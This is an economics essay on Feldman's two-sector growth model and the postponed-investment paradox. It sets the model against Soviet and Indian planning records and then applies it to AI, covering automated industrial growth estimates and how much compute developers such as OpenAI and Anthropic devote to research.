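A planner with a finite horizon can avoid neglecting the years after the plan by setting a terminal condition, such as a minimum capacity for making machines in the final year. Chakravarty notes that finite plans need such conditions. He also mentions maximising the value of what the economy has at the end of the plan, which he says many people do not find particularly appealing. The two-sector model gives a good reason for that. A planner who wants the largest possible stock of capital in year five builds no mills at all, and if every later five-year plan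 has the same goal, no planner ever builds one.

An infinite horizon also poses a problem, because the model assumes surplus labour and no country has that for ever. Weitzman argued that this matters little at first. If enough workers are unemployed, planners can start with the infinite-horizon solution without much error, even though they know they will have to abandon it at full employment.

### The planner who always postpones the switch

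Feldman's condition that the sacrifice be temporary is hard to apply when each delay looks worthwhile. A planner with η = 0 values an additional shirt equally however many shirts people already have. Suppose this planner intends to put every new machine into machine-building until some date and into mills afterwards. Delaying that date by a year lets the country add 35 per cent more mill capacity in every later year. After a 3 per cent reduction for discounting, the delay raises the value of the plan's gains by 31 per cent.

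The same calculation gives the same answer every year after that, so the planner never switches and consumption stays at 27 forever. This is worse than switching on any date. Economists call this the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge.

Weitzman excludes such cases by assuming that ρ is greater than (1 − η)β. Another year of full ploughback raises later consumption in proportion to β, but the benefit rises only in proportion to (1 − η)β, because people value additional goods less as they grow richer. If that is still more than ρ, further delay is always better and no best plan exists. In the example, a best plan requires η to be above 0.9. The wait is 17 years at an η of 0.95 and 22 years at 0.91, and it increases without limit as η falls towards 0.9. Higher productivity raises this threshold, to 0.99 if β is 3.

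A planner who satisfies Weitzman's condition can still postpone the switch by changing the preferences. If the government starts with η = 3, mill-building is due to begin after 4.5 years. At that point, the government decides that it had given too little weight to future generations and lowers η to 2, which adds 2.2 years to the wait. It then lowers η to 1, which adds another eight. Each plan is optimal for its value of η, but people wait 14.6 years in total without any increase in consumption.

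In year ten, people could not tell whether their government would start building mills in year 14.6 or never would. In both cases, λ is 1, consumption is 27, and the capital-goods sector grows at the same rate. The government can give people something to check only by committing in advance to a date or an observable condition.

Spulber's 1964 chapter *Efficiency and the Rate of Growth* quotes Feldman as giving "ten or at the maximum fifteen years" for rebuilding the productive relationships of the whole economy. Feldman's own numerical example sets β at 0.485 and K1/K2 at 0.2. With those figures, a planner with η = 2 and ρ = 0.03 would need only about three years of full ploughback. Feldman's colleague Kovalevskii promised American levels of consumption in ten years and three times those levels in fifteen. Such deadlines constrain a government only if somebody can hold it to them, and by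 1930 Soviet economists who doubted the targets were facing arrest.

### Who may decide how long people wait

The claim that a higher λ raises long-run growth is factual, and evidence can count against it, for instance by showing that β falls when planners add machines quickly. How much waiting is acceptable is a value judgement. We can express that judgement precisely with ρ and η, but they don't justify it. An engineer who knew β exactly would still need a value judgement to choose between a wait of 6.7 years and one of 4.5. When Weitzman tried rough numbers on his own results, he called η the biggest unknown.

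The longest-running dispute has been about ρ. Frank Ramsey in 1928 and Roy Harrod in 1948 condemned any discounting of future benefits because they thought the only defensible choice was to weight present and future generations equally. In the example, how much ρ matters depends on η. Lowering ρ from 0.03 to zero lengthens the wait only from 6.7 to 7.3 years when η = 2, but from 14.6 years to forever when η = 1.

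Equal treatment can therefore leave a planner with no best plan. Koopmans found the same problem in a one-sector model with a growing population. The planner in that model could give equal weight to consumption per head at every date, but no best plan existed if every person who would ever live counted equally. He concluded that when the future has no end, mathematics rules out some ethical principles that a planner might otherwise choose.

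In a reply published in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a discussant accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion as a fallacious inference. The discussant argued that if time also ran back infinitely into the past, even a positive discount rate would be impossible in an economy without growth, and Koopmans's reasoning would leave people no choice of time preference. The exchange shows at least that a conclusion about discounting can depend heavily on how a model treats infinity, a choice no real planner faces.

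The values of ρ and η also depend on whose preferences they describe. Koopmans, in *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth*, describes a school, represented by the economist Peter Bauer, that favours whatever balance between generations results from people's own decisions to save. The two-sector model instead uses the preferences of a single planner. In explaining where those preferences come from, Weitzman wrote that after a revolution "tastes are imposed" that usually raise the desired growth rate. The Soviet leaders fit this description well, since according to *Efficiency and the Rate of Growth* they believed that they alone must set the level of capital accumulation. The algebra is the same whether voters, a government or a dictator chose the values, so calling a path "optimal" does not show that anyone had the right to impose it.

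Even a planner whose preferences are widely shared has to decide who must wait. The model tracks only total consumption, but a 6.7-year wait affects an unemployed labourer differently from a civil servant. Chakravarty asked what a country following the fastest route to full employment should do about people who are unemployed today. He thought it could give them more weight when defining the best plan, but would also need a way to transfer goods to them. He wanted planners and policymakers to use growth models as benchmarks for discussion, not as blueprints.

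An AI developer could follow the same two-phase plan by holding the compute that serves users constant and putting all its new compute into research. Users would have to trust that the wait will end, because in the meantime they could not tell a developer that plans to expand service later from one that never will. If research were like Feldman's machine-building, the developer could not promise to switch once further research stops being worthwhile, because with a constant β further investment is always worthwhile. It would therefore need to state beforehand either a date or a condition it can expect to meet, such as research reaching a set share of compute, after which compute for users would grow at the same rate as compute for research.

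## What the strategy produced in the Soviet Union and India

In the two-sector model, a country with little heavy industry should put every new machine into the capital-goods sector for some years. Neither the Soviet Union nor India did this. Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, puts the Soviet ploughback share at 7 per cent in the 1920s and 23 per cent by the mid-1930s, and Indian planners aimed for a third. Both governments also made many other changes at the same time, so their histories are at best rough tests of the model.

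*Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2013) overstates the connection between Feldman's model and Stalin's policies when it calls the model their theoretical basis. Feldman had lost his standing by 1930, and he had advised giving fuller use of existing plant priority over new heavy industry. His model also left out foreign trade, whereas the Soviet state exported grain to pay for foreign equipment, copied its car plant at Gorky from Ford, and modelled the steelworks at Magnitogorsk on one in Gary, Indiana.

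Still, the Soviet economy moved in the direction Feldman had proposed, toward capital goods. Between 1928 and 1940, pig iron output rose by a factor of 4.5 and machine tool output by a factor of 20, according to slides by Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2012).

### Allen's simulations of the 1930s

Allen built a model of the Soviet economy and used it to simulate the years 1928 to 1939 under different policies, varying the ploughback share among other settings.

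He also varied how firms hired workers. A firm with a hard budget constraint has to cover its costs, so it stops hiring when another worker would add less to output than the wage. With a soft budget constraint, the state sets an output target and the bank lends the firm whatever it needs to reach that target. Soviet firms of the 1930s had soft budget constraints and took on people whom a profit-seeking firm would have left unemployed. Finally, Allen varied farm policy, with peasants either trading freely, as they had under the New Economic Policy (NEP) of the 1920s, or working on collective farms that had to deliver food at low prices set by the state.

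The table gives his results for the capital stock outside agriculture in 1939, in billions of 1937 roubles. The actual stock was 136.3 in 1928 and 344.7 in 1939.

| Ploughback share | Hard budgets, free farm trade | Soft budgets, free farm trade | Soft budgets, collective farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 162.9 | 192.7 | 201.0 |
| 0.12 | 186.3 | 225.1 | 237.3 |
| 0.17 | 215.2 | 263.6 | 281.1 |
| 0.23 | 258.7 | 318.0 | 343.9 |

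With hard budgets, raising the ploughback share from 0.07 to 0.23 leaves the country with 59 per cent more capital in 1939 than it would have had at the lower share. Allen describes this as a jump of 90 per cent, but that figure is the increase since 1928. Soft budgets then add 23 per cent, and collectivisation adds another 8 per cent. The policies reinforce one another, so the higher ploughback share adds 71 per cent, rather than 59, when the other two are already in place.

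The last cell is within 0.3 per cent of the true figure, and Allen concludes that the investment strategy and soft budgets completely explain Soviet accumulation. The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because his model already contains Feldman's mechanism and a higher ploughback share was therefore bound to produce more capital. But the simulations also estimate the size of this effect using Soviet numbers, and it is large.

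The results for consumption are more interesting, because the model allows consumption to end the period either higher or lower than it would otherwise have been. Allen finds that the higher share had raised consumption per head by 1940, so Feldman's projections came true within a decade. The simple equations give a similar answer. If a country raises λ from 0.07 to 0.23, its consumption catches up with what it would have been without the increase after about seven and a half years if β1 is 0.3, or eleven years if β1 is 0.2.

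Economists disagree about whether Soviet consumption per head rose in the 1930s. Abram Bergson, the leading Western authority on Soviet national income, found in 1961 that it did not. Allen, using later evidence and a different price index, estimates that it rose by a quarter, with the gains going to people who lived in towns or moved there.

Collectivisation did little for growth in these simulations. In the mid-1930s it lowered output, investment, consumption and population. By 1939 output, investment and consumption were slightly higher than they would have been under free farm trade, because low farm incomes and state terror drove peasants into the towns, where the new factories could employ them. Allen concludes that Stalin was not necessary, since the NEP combined with planning and heavy industry would have achieved nearly the same growth.

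### The comparison with Tsarist Russia

Cheremukhin, Golosov, Guriev and Tsyvinski asked whether Stalin's economy did better than the one Russia had before 1914. They started from a textbook market economy with two sectors, agriculture and everything else, in which workers and capital move until neither could produce anything more valuable in the other sector. Real economies fall short of this, and economists call the measured gaps "wedges". They calculated the wedges and each sector's productivity for 1885–1913 and 1928–40. They then projected the Tsarist economy forward with its old wedges and productivity trend, as if there had been no revolution.

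Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2014) report in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* that Soviet GDP per head in 1940 was just above the pre-1913 trend, so the Soviet Union gained little on this comparison. Even that gain may be overstated, because they value output at 1913 prices. Manufactured goods were scarce and expensive in 1913, so an economy that switched from grain to machinery appears to grow faster at those prices.

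About 30 per cent of the labour force left agriculture in twelve years, but the new factories were inefficient. Between 1928 and 1940, capital outside agriculture grew by a factor of 4.4 and labour by a factor of 3.7, but output grew by a factor of only 2.75. According to the 2013 paper, productivity in that sector was 25 per cent lower in 1940 than in 1928. This counts against "big push" theories, in which a government that builds many industries at once makes each of them more productive.

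The same paper measures the effect on people as a percentage of their consumption. From 1928 to 1940 they were 24 per cent worse off than under the projected Tsarist economy. About 14 points of this come from the small capital stock left in 1928 after war and revolution, which the five-year plans did not cause, and about 10 come from the policies themselves. People who lived from 1940 onwards gained 16.5 per cent, assuming no Second World War. For someone who lived through both periods, the result is a loss of 1 per cent, or a gain of 5 per cent if the poor starting point is left out.

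The Soviet Union went through a sacrifice followed by a gain, as in Feldman's model, but the sacrifice had a different cause. In the model, existing mills keep producing as before while the country builds steelworks. In the Soviet Union, the largest loss in the 1930s came from the collapse of farm productivity. The state seized grain and deported many of the most capable farmers. Peasants slaughtered their livestock, and the number of working horses fell from 27 million in 1928 to 16 million in July 1933. Factories had to make tractors to replace the horses, which took half of the country's high-quality steel in 1932, so squeezing consumers in this way slowed the building of heavy industry.

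These welfare figures leave out the dead. The historians Davies, Harrison and Wheatcroft, whom the 2014 paper cites, reviewed the estimates and suggested that there may have been 8.5 million excess deaths between 1927 and 1936, most of them in the famine of 1933. Farm output per head was still above its level in the late nineteenth century, so the country had enough food to prevent these deaths. The famine resulted from how the state collected and distributed grain, not from anything Feldman's equations required. Allen's figures suggest that the country gained very little capital from these policies.

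Only Allen's study evaluates Feldman's strategy, so the two studies don't disagree about it. The other study puts steelworks and textile mills in the same sector and lets capital move between that sector and farming, so it could not detect a change in λ. In *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, a Broadstreet interview, Sergei Guriev fairly objects that the model his team built derives the division of capital between sectors from people's choices and the measured wedges, whereas Allen sets it by hand.

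The studies also compare the Soviet Union with different alternatives. Allen's weakest counterfactual is a market economy that keeps the investment pattern of the 1920s and accumulates hardly any capital per head. The Tsarist projection is a harder standard to beat, and Japan is harder still. The 2013 paper estimates that people would have been 31 per cent better off than under Stalin if Russia's wedges and productivity had changed as Japan's did after 1913. The 2014 paper attributes much of Tsarist Russia's backwardness to monopolies that kept industrial output low. Without their effects, GDP in 1940 would have been about 50 per cent higher than in the Tsarist projection.

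The two sides largely agree on collectivisation. Guriev says that a continued NEP would have done substantially better than Stalin's policies, but the calculation behind this depends heavily on the assumed growth of industrial productivity. At the Tsarist rate of 0.5 per cent a year, the NEP and Stalin's policies come out almost equal. The NEP comes out 20 per cent ahead only at Japan's rate of 2 per cent.

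### Why Soviet growth slowed after the 1950s

In the model, growth speeds up as investment takes a larger share of output, but in the Soviet Union the share rose and growth slowed. According to Popov (2006), in *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy*, output per worker grew by about 6 per cent a year in the 1950s, 3 in the 1960s, 2 in the 1970s and 1 in the 1980s, while investment rose from 15 per cent of output in 1950 to over 30 per cent in 1985. Ofer, in *Soviet Economic Growth*, dates the rise earlier and puts investment at a steady 27 to 29 per cent from about 1960. If so, the share had mostly stopped rising before the worst of the slowdown.

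Either way, investment was yielding less and less. Total output grew by 5.7 per cent a year in the 1950s and 2 per cent in the early 1980s. Taking investment as 20 per cent of output in the first period and 30 per cent in the second, each rouble invested added about 0.28 roubles to yearly output in the 1950s and 0.07 in the 1980s. (Some of that money only replaced old equipment, so these are not quite β.)

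The decline had started long before. Popov reproduces estimates by the economists Easterly and Fischer in which capital per unit of output rose by 2.8 per cent a year from 1928 to 1939. At that rate, output per unit of capital fell by roughly a quarter over the eleven years. In his second variant of the first Five-Year Plan, Feldman had hoped it would rise by two thirds.

One explanation is that the country ran out of spare workers. Feldman assumed that there would always be someone to operate a new machine. That was true in 1928, when millions of peasants were underemployed, but often not by the 1970s. Allen reports that unfilled jobs on the first shift rose from 1 per cent in 1960 to 4.9 per cent in 1970 and 12.2 per cent in 1985. The shortage was most severe in machine building, the sector that was supposed to drive growth. In the main workshops of machine-building plants, as many as 45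 per cent of jobs were vacant in the late 1980s, and there were 63 workers for every 100 machines.

A shortage of workers need not stop growth if each worker can use more or better machines. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can take the place of labour. When it is 1, the value that most studies of growth assume, extra machines keep adding a fair amount to output even when workers are scarce. In 1970 Martin Weitzman estimated it at only 0.4 for the Soviet Union, which means that extra machines soon add very little. Allen put Weitzman's estimate into a simple growth model with the actual investment rates, and it came within 10 per cent of Soviet GDP per head in 1989. (Economists now ask the same question about AI research, with compute and researchers as the two inputs.)

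Allen nevertheless doubts the estimated elasticity of 0.4, because Japan also invested heavily and its growth did not stall. In 1950 GDP per head was $1,873 in Japan and $2,834 in the Soviet Union, in 1991 dollars. Both countries then raised investment to more than a third of output, and by 1989 Japan had reached $17,757 and the Soviet Union $7,078. Capital per worker rose even further in Japan, so if machines were such poor substitutes for workers, Japanese growth should have stalled too. The estimate is also unusually low compared with those for other industrial countries.

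His own explanation is that Soviet planners wasted the money they invested. When investment adds to the capital stock without adding to output, it looks in the statistics as though capital cannot replace labour. He points to two decisions. The first was to shift money, from the 1960s, from building new factories to refitting old ones, although expanding an old steelworks cost 55 per cent more than building the same capacity on a new site. Between 1975 and 1985, capital in the iron and steel industry grew by 55 per cent and output by 10 per cent. The second was to keep mining the country's own coal, oil and ore as the cheap deposits ran out, which meant moving into Siberia. In the coal industry, 62 per cent more capital and a quarter more workers produced 4 per cent more coal.

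Popov blames almost the opposite mistake. He thinks planners replaced too little old equipment, because stopping a plant to refit it would have put that year's output target at risk. Soviet industry retired 2 to 3 per cent of its capital a year, against 4 to 5 per cent in American manufacturing, and kept machines running for about 26 years on average. As a result, a planned economy has a life cycle. Plants built in the 1930s were most useful in the 1950s, and a generation later much of the capital stock was wearing out at once.

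Allen's account of where the money went can be reconciled with Popov's account of what it failed to do. Allen notes that plants in the Russian Republic that got money for reconstruction in the early 1970s increased their workforces by 18 per cent. If they needed more workers, they probably weren't replacing much of their old equipment. Managers may well have used the funds to add new machines and kept the old ones, in which case both accounts are right.

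Many specialists on the Soviet Union instead blamed its poor incentives to innovate. Managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and introducing a new process would interrupt production. But the same incentives existed in the 1950s, when growth was fast, so they can't easily explain a sharp fall around 1970.

The arms race fits the timing of the slowdown better. The CIA estimated that defence spending rose from 12 per cent of GDP in 1966–70 to 16 per cent in 1981–85. Allen thinks this increase was too small to matter much in itself, but that the military took the best engineers and laboratories from civilian industry. Productivity growth, the part of output growth not explained by extra labour, capital and land, fell from 1.5 per cent a year in the 1960s to minus 0.5 per cent in the early 1980s. If the arms race caused all of that fall, it explains over half of the slowdown.

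Some of these explanations rest on conflicting assumptions, so they cannot all be added together. Productivity growth falls only if the elasticity of substitution is 1. With Weitzman's 0.4, productivity grows by a steady 1.1 or 1.2 per cent a year from the 1950s to the 1980s, which leaves no productivity slowdown for the arms race to explain. The end of surplus labour is the strongest explanation, since both Weitzman and Allen start from it. They differ over whether better planning could have kept growth going afterwards. Japan's record suggests that it could, although Japan also bought its raw materials wherever they were cheapest.

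Ofer puts consumption at 73 per cent of Soviet output in 1928, 64 per cent in 1950 and 55 per cent in 1980. Consumers still became much better off, because output grew about tenfold between 1928 and 1985. In the model's best plan, the consumption share stops falling once the investment share reaches its target. But on Ofer's figures, the Soviet investment share levelled off around 1960 and defence took more of what was left.

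### India's Second Five-Year Plan

India followed its model more openly. Mahalanobis used a four-sector version for the Second Five-Year Plan (1956–1961) and set it out in *The Approach of Operational Research to Planning in India* (1955). He kept the capital-goods sector and split consumer goods into factory products, household products (including farm produce) and services. For each sector he estimated how much income a rupee of investment would add and how much capital each new job needed.

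The government wanted to raise national income by 5 per cent a year and create about 11 million jobs in five years. Mahalanobis set the capital-goods share at one third for long-run growth. With total investment given, that left three unknown shares and three conditions: all the shares had to add up to one, and the plan had to meet the income and jobs targets. Solving these equations gave the following plan, in crores of rupees (a crore is ten million).

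| Sector | Investment | Extra yearly income | New jobs (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital goods | 1,850 | 370 | 0.9 |
| Factory consumer goods | 980 | 340 | 1.1 |
| Household products and farming | 1,180 | 1,470 | 4.7 |
| Services | 1,600 | 720 | 4.3 |
| Total | 5,610 | 2,900 | 11.0 |

In *A Note on Professor Mahalanobis' Model of Indian Economic Planning* (1959), the Japanese economist Ryutaro Komiya pointed out a basic flaw in this. Mahalanobis had looked for a plan that met his targets, without asking whether the same money could produce more income and jobs. The table's figures show that it could. Household production adds 1.25 rupees of yearly income per rupee invested and needs 2,500 rupees of capital per job, while factories add 0.35 rupees and need 8,750. Moving 100 crores from factories to households would therefore add 90 crores of yearly income and nearly 300,000 jobs. If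 all the investment in consumer goods went to households, the plan would yield about 5,070 crores of extra income and 16 million jobs.

Nobody would want that plan, because people could not use so much handloom cloth and would have no new services. But the equations leave out what people want to buy. If demand was the reason for investing in factories and services, the model should have included it, and the estimate of 1.25 would probably have fallen as household production expanded.

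Komiya's argument does little to undermine the one-third share for capital goods. That sector has the worst figures in the table for both income and employment, so moving any rupee from it to another sector would also raise both within five years. Mahalanobis accepted lower income and employment over that period in exchange for faster growth later.

The plan the government adopted in 1956 was looser than the calculation. It aimed to raise national income by 25 per cent in five years and create about 8 million jobs outside agriculture. National income rose by about 20 per cent. Industry and mining got less than a fifth of public spending, and transport and communications got considerably more. Railways and power stations serve both steelworks and cotton mills, so India's actual ploughback share is hard to determine.

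India's first serious problem was a shortage of foreign exchange. It had to order equipment for its new steelworks from Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union because it could not yet make its own. It also had to import more food than planned. The government had expected to draw 200 crore rupees from its foreign-exchange reserves over five years, but used more than that in the first year. In the two years to March 1958, the reserves fell by more than half. The government restricted imports, cut the plan back to a core of projects and asked for foreign aid. In August 1958 the World Bank brought India's main creditors together to provide the aid.

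Feldman's model assumes a closed economy, so this crisis could not happen in it. India was importing machines to invest more than its own plants allowed, and its investment became limited by foreign currency. Mahalanobis could fairly argue that this shortage was why India needed its own machine-building industry. But India had to get through the years before that industry existed, and his equations did not show how much foreign currency this would take.

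Later judgements of India's strategy have been mixed. The economy grew by nearly 4 per cent a year in the 1950s, up from about 1 per cent a year in the first half of the century, and the country learned to make much of its own machinery. Industrial growth then slowed in the mid-1960s. Some economists have blamed the emphasis on heavy industry, and others the cuts in public investment after 1965.

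We can't settle the matter from India's record, because the effects of the strategy would have taken too long to appear. In Mahalanobis's 1953 table, the choice of ploughback share makes almost no difference to national income after fifteen years, less than one bad monsoon could make. With his later, more favourable estimate of 0.2 for β1, a country that raised its ploughback share from a tenth to a third in 1956 would have seen consumption catch up in about 1968. By then India had fought wars with China and Pakistan, suffered two severe droughts and suspended its five-year plans.

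The Soviet Union raised λ for long enough to see an effect, but it also collectivised its farms, gave firms soft budgets and copied foreign factories. Economists can't observe what would have happened if it had done all this without raising λ, so only a simulation can separate the causes, and the answer depends on what the simulation assumes. The model's premises are easier to test, because economists can measure them directly. Two of them failed in the Soviet Union. The productivity of capital fell in the 1930s and again after 1950, and by the 1970s there were no longer enough workers for the new machines.

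## What counts as the capital-goods sector in AI

A chip cannot make another chip in the way that a steelworks can supply the steel for another steelworks. New chips come from specialised factories called fabs, which need lithography machines, pure chemicals, a lot of electricity and many skilled workers. A developer that moves chips from serving users to research does not gain any chips by doing so, so anyone who compares the developer with Feldman's planners has to say what the capital-goods sector is.

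The table gives two possible answers. In the physical mapping, which keeps Feldman's meaning, the capital-goods sector is plant that makes more plant. In the research mapping, it is research compute, because research makes every chip more useful.

| | Physical mapping | Research mapping |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Mines, steelworks, machine-tool plants, fabs, the power stations and data centres that run them, and eventually robot factories | Research compute |
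| K2 | Plant that makes goods and services for people, including data centres that serve users | Compute that serves users |
| λ | Share of new plant and robots that goes into K1 | Share of added compute that goes to research |
| β1 | New plant made each year per unit of K1 | Useful work that research adds each year, per unit of research compute |
| Who chooses λ | Investors and governments across the whole economy | A single developer |

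### Factories that build factories

If robots and AI systems could do all the work in mines, in factories and on building sites, Feldman's assumption of unlimited labour would hold again, because the capital-goods sector could make its own workers. His assumption of a closed economy would also hold if the analogy covered the whole world, because the world has no foreign suppliers.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work out how fast an economy would grow if machines could replace people in making capital goods but never improved. If the economy reinvests a fraction s of its output, its capital grows at the rate sβ1 − δ. This is the two-sector growth rate after depreciation, λβ1 − δ, with s in place of λ. This rate is constant, and for a given technology it depends only on the share reinvested. It rises over time only if the machines get better at making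 machines.

In the variant closest to Feldman's, people still have to help make consumer goods, and their number is fixed. Consumption then grows at only a fraction of the rate of capital. If that fraction is one third and capital grows at 18 per cent a year, consumption grows at 6 per cent. In Feldman's model it would approach 18 per cent, because new mills always find weavers. (Trammell and Korinek put this variant aside because it relies on a particular form of the production function.)

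Constant growth also requires that natural resources never run short. Trammell and Korinek put the share of world income going to natural resources below 5 per cent. If a fixed resource had a weight of 5 per cent in production, each tenfold increase in capital would lower output per unit of capital by about 11 per cent. Growth would slow gradually and, without better technology, eventually stop.

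In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates the fastest rate at which all industries could expand together if they reinvested everything they made. He starts from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry holds. In his model, he replaces every industry's workers with robots and computer chips, then calculates the growth rate using a method of John von Neumann's.

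On these figures, output doubles roughly every year. The cost of robots and chips makes little difference to the result, even at ten times what he assumes, because they are a small part of what the economy has to build. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services going to people. *The Industrial Explosion*, a separate study, also tentatively concludes that self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year with current physical technology. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

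### What construction time does to growth

The equations in Feldman's model put a new machine to work the moment it is finished, and they ignore the time it takes to build. A steelworks under construction uses up steel without making any. If new plant takes L years to enter service, and the economy reinvests everything, its growth rate g satisfies

g = β1e^(−gL)

when nothing wears out. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, one of the technical posts behind Binder's essay, uses this equation to explain why delays hurt a fast-growing economy most. With the β1 of 0.3 from the earlier examples, a one-year delay lowers growth from 0.3 to 0.24 a year. With a β1 of 3, the same delay lowers it from 3 to 1.05. Doubling β1 again, to 6, raises growth only to 1.43. Once growth is this fast, shorter building times matter more than more productive plant.

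*Part 3* gives each industry in the full set its own delay and finds a maximum growth rate of 0.68 a year, a doubling time of about twelve months. The delays are short because *Part 3* assumes that AI removes all the time spent on permits and that every project goes as fast as the fastest on record. If all new plant took two years to enter service and β1 were 0.8, the simple equation would give a doubling time of 22 months.

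The same post then asks what would happen if an automated economy also changed how it makes things, still without new inventions:

| Production methods | Maximum growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US methods of 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and services for human workers | 0.88 | 9 to 10 months |
| Also with better management, less durable equipment and more labour-intensive methods | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 months |
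| With some methods from US industry since 1947 instead of the shift to labour | 1.69–1.84 | 4 to 5 months |

The lower rows are much less certain. Binder is most confident about removing the offices, and the other changes rely on rough estimates of how far equipment or methods could change. All four rows also assume that factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency.

The last row surprisingly implies that old factories would suit a robot economy better than new ones. The growth rate that American production methods could support, if labour were free, has more than halved since 1947. Over that time industry replaced workers with machinery, which raised both output per worker and capital per unit of output. Feldman's warning against copying the techniques of the leading industrial countries applies even more strongly when robots make labour cheap.

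An economy cannot reach these rates at once. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, so the United States has relatively few plants that make machinery. In Binder's simulations, electricity generation takes about four years to double after full automation and another two to double again. Power stations need a lot of capital and every industry needs power, so slow growth in electricity generation limits the other industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* generalizes this into a rule that the whole economy's growth is capped by the time any essential industry takes to recoup the value of its capital. Feldman's model has the same kind of cap. At a β1 of 0.3, plant takes 3.3 years to produce new plant of equal value, so growth can't exceed 30% a year.

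All this depends on machines being able to do the work, which the tables cannot show. Binder argues that a few exceptions would matter little. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that they can all learn the remaining task. Trammell and Korinek report that unpublished work by one of them on the supply chains for robots and computer equipment found little evidence that a growth explosion led by capital goods had begun.

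Chips may also be a bigger constraint than their cost suggests. A fab needs a long period of adjustment after construction before most of its chips work, and *Part 3* treats some of that time as unavoidable. Chips were already scarce in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of a GPU had risen by about 30 per cent that year.

The physical mapping fits Feldman's model closely, but no AI developer makes the model's central choice. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. For now, both companies can expand their compute faster than the supply of chips grows by renting a larger share of it. If the two began with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about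 80 per cent after five years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than fabs and power stations allowed, so growth in the physical mapping would limit growth in the research mapping.

### Research as the capital-goods sector

When people ask how much compute a developer should reinvest, they mean the research mapping. Suppose a developer has 100 chips and uses 50 for research and 50 to serve users. If a year of research doubles capability, A, the 50 serving chips can do the work that 100 did before. The research chips also become twice as useful for research that consists of running AI models.

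A developer can use a better algorithm on every chip at once, so the algorithm, unlike a new machine, does not have to go to one sector or the other. The developer has to divide only the chips between the sectors, so λ in the research mapping can refer only to chips.

Even if a developer gives every added chip to research, its service to users can still improve, because the chips already serving them run better models. Users therefore need not face the long wait that full ploughback imposes on consumers in Feldman's model.

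We can make a rough estimate of β1. Research raises the useful work of all the developer's compute, but the developer uses only a fraction u of it for research, so β1 is the growth rate of A divided by u. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2025 review by Eth and Davidson, which found that the compute needed for a given AI capability had roughly halved every year, so A grew at a rate of about 0.69 per year. If half of all compute goes to research, β1 is about 1.4, or twice Binder's basic rate for an automated economy.

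That number is probably too high for this purpose because it counts all the progress as the output of research compute, although human researchers made much of it and their numbers and tools were growing. It also doesn't show what would happen if u changed, since doubling research compute may not double the rate of progress.

### How much compute goes to research

The available figures come mostly from press reports of internal accounts and from the documents of companies that have sold shares to the public.

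The best-known figure is for 2024, when Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on inference, a research share of 74 per cent. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI was spreading the research compute cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted that cost as $2 billion. Assuming three years would raise the share to 77 per cent, and making no adjustment would lower it to 69 per cent. The underlying documents date from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last part of the year.

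By 2025 the division was roughly even. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute that year, including about $8 billion on research and training. For Anthropic, Epoch AI estimates $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference, a research share of 60 per cent. It calculated the inference figure from Anthropic's reported revenue and profit margin, and calls its estimates for the company "somewhat speculative". Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their accounts when they listed their shares. They spent 79 and 95 per cent of their compute budgets on research in parts of 2025, when they had little revenue.

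These shares are far higher than anything the development planners tried. The Soviet Union raised its ploughback share to only 23 per cent in the 1930s. A research share of one half corresponds to a K1/K2 of 1, and OpenAI's ratio of about 2.8 in 2024 was past the point where Feldman saw much to gain from raising it. A young company can sustain a higher share than a country because it can cover its expenses with investors' money, while a country has to feed itself from what its consumer-goods sector makes.

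The totals in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026), which estimates the total compute that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI measures compute in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and converts other chips to H100s by their rated speed.

| Developer | Compute, in H100s | 90 per cent interval | Research share in 2025 |
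|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | about 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | unknown, perhaps over half |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | about 60% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | unknown |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | unknown |

The totals vary in reliability. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's spending, was close to the first, at 1.64 million H100s. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) mostly uses two large data centres whose chips are well documented, although Epoch AI's own documentation gives a slightly higher total of 635,000.

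The other three involve more guesswork. Anthropic's total relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI estimated how many chips the parent company had in operation and then what fraction went to the AI lab. It estimated a little under half for DeepMind and about half for Meta's lab, with wide margins of error, because both parents also use AI chips to choose ads and recommend content.

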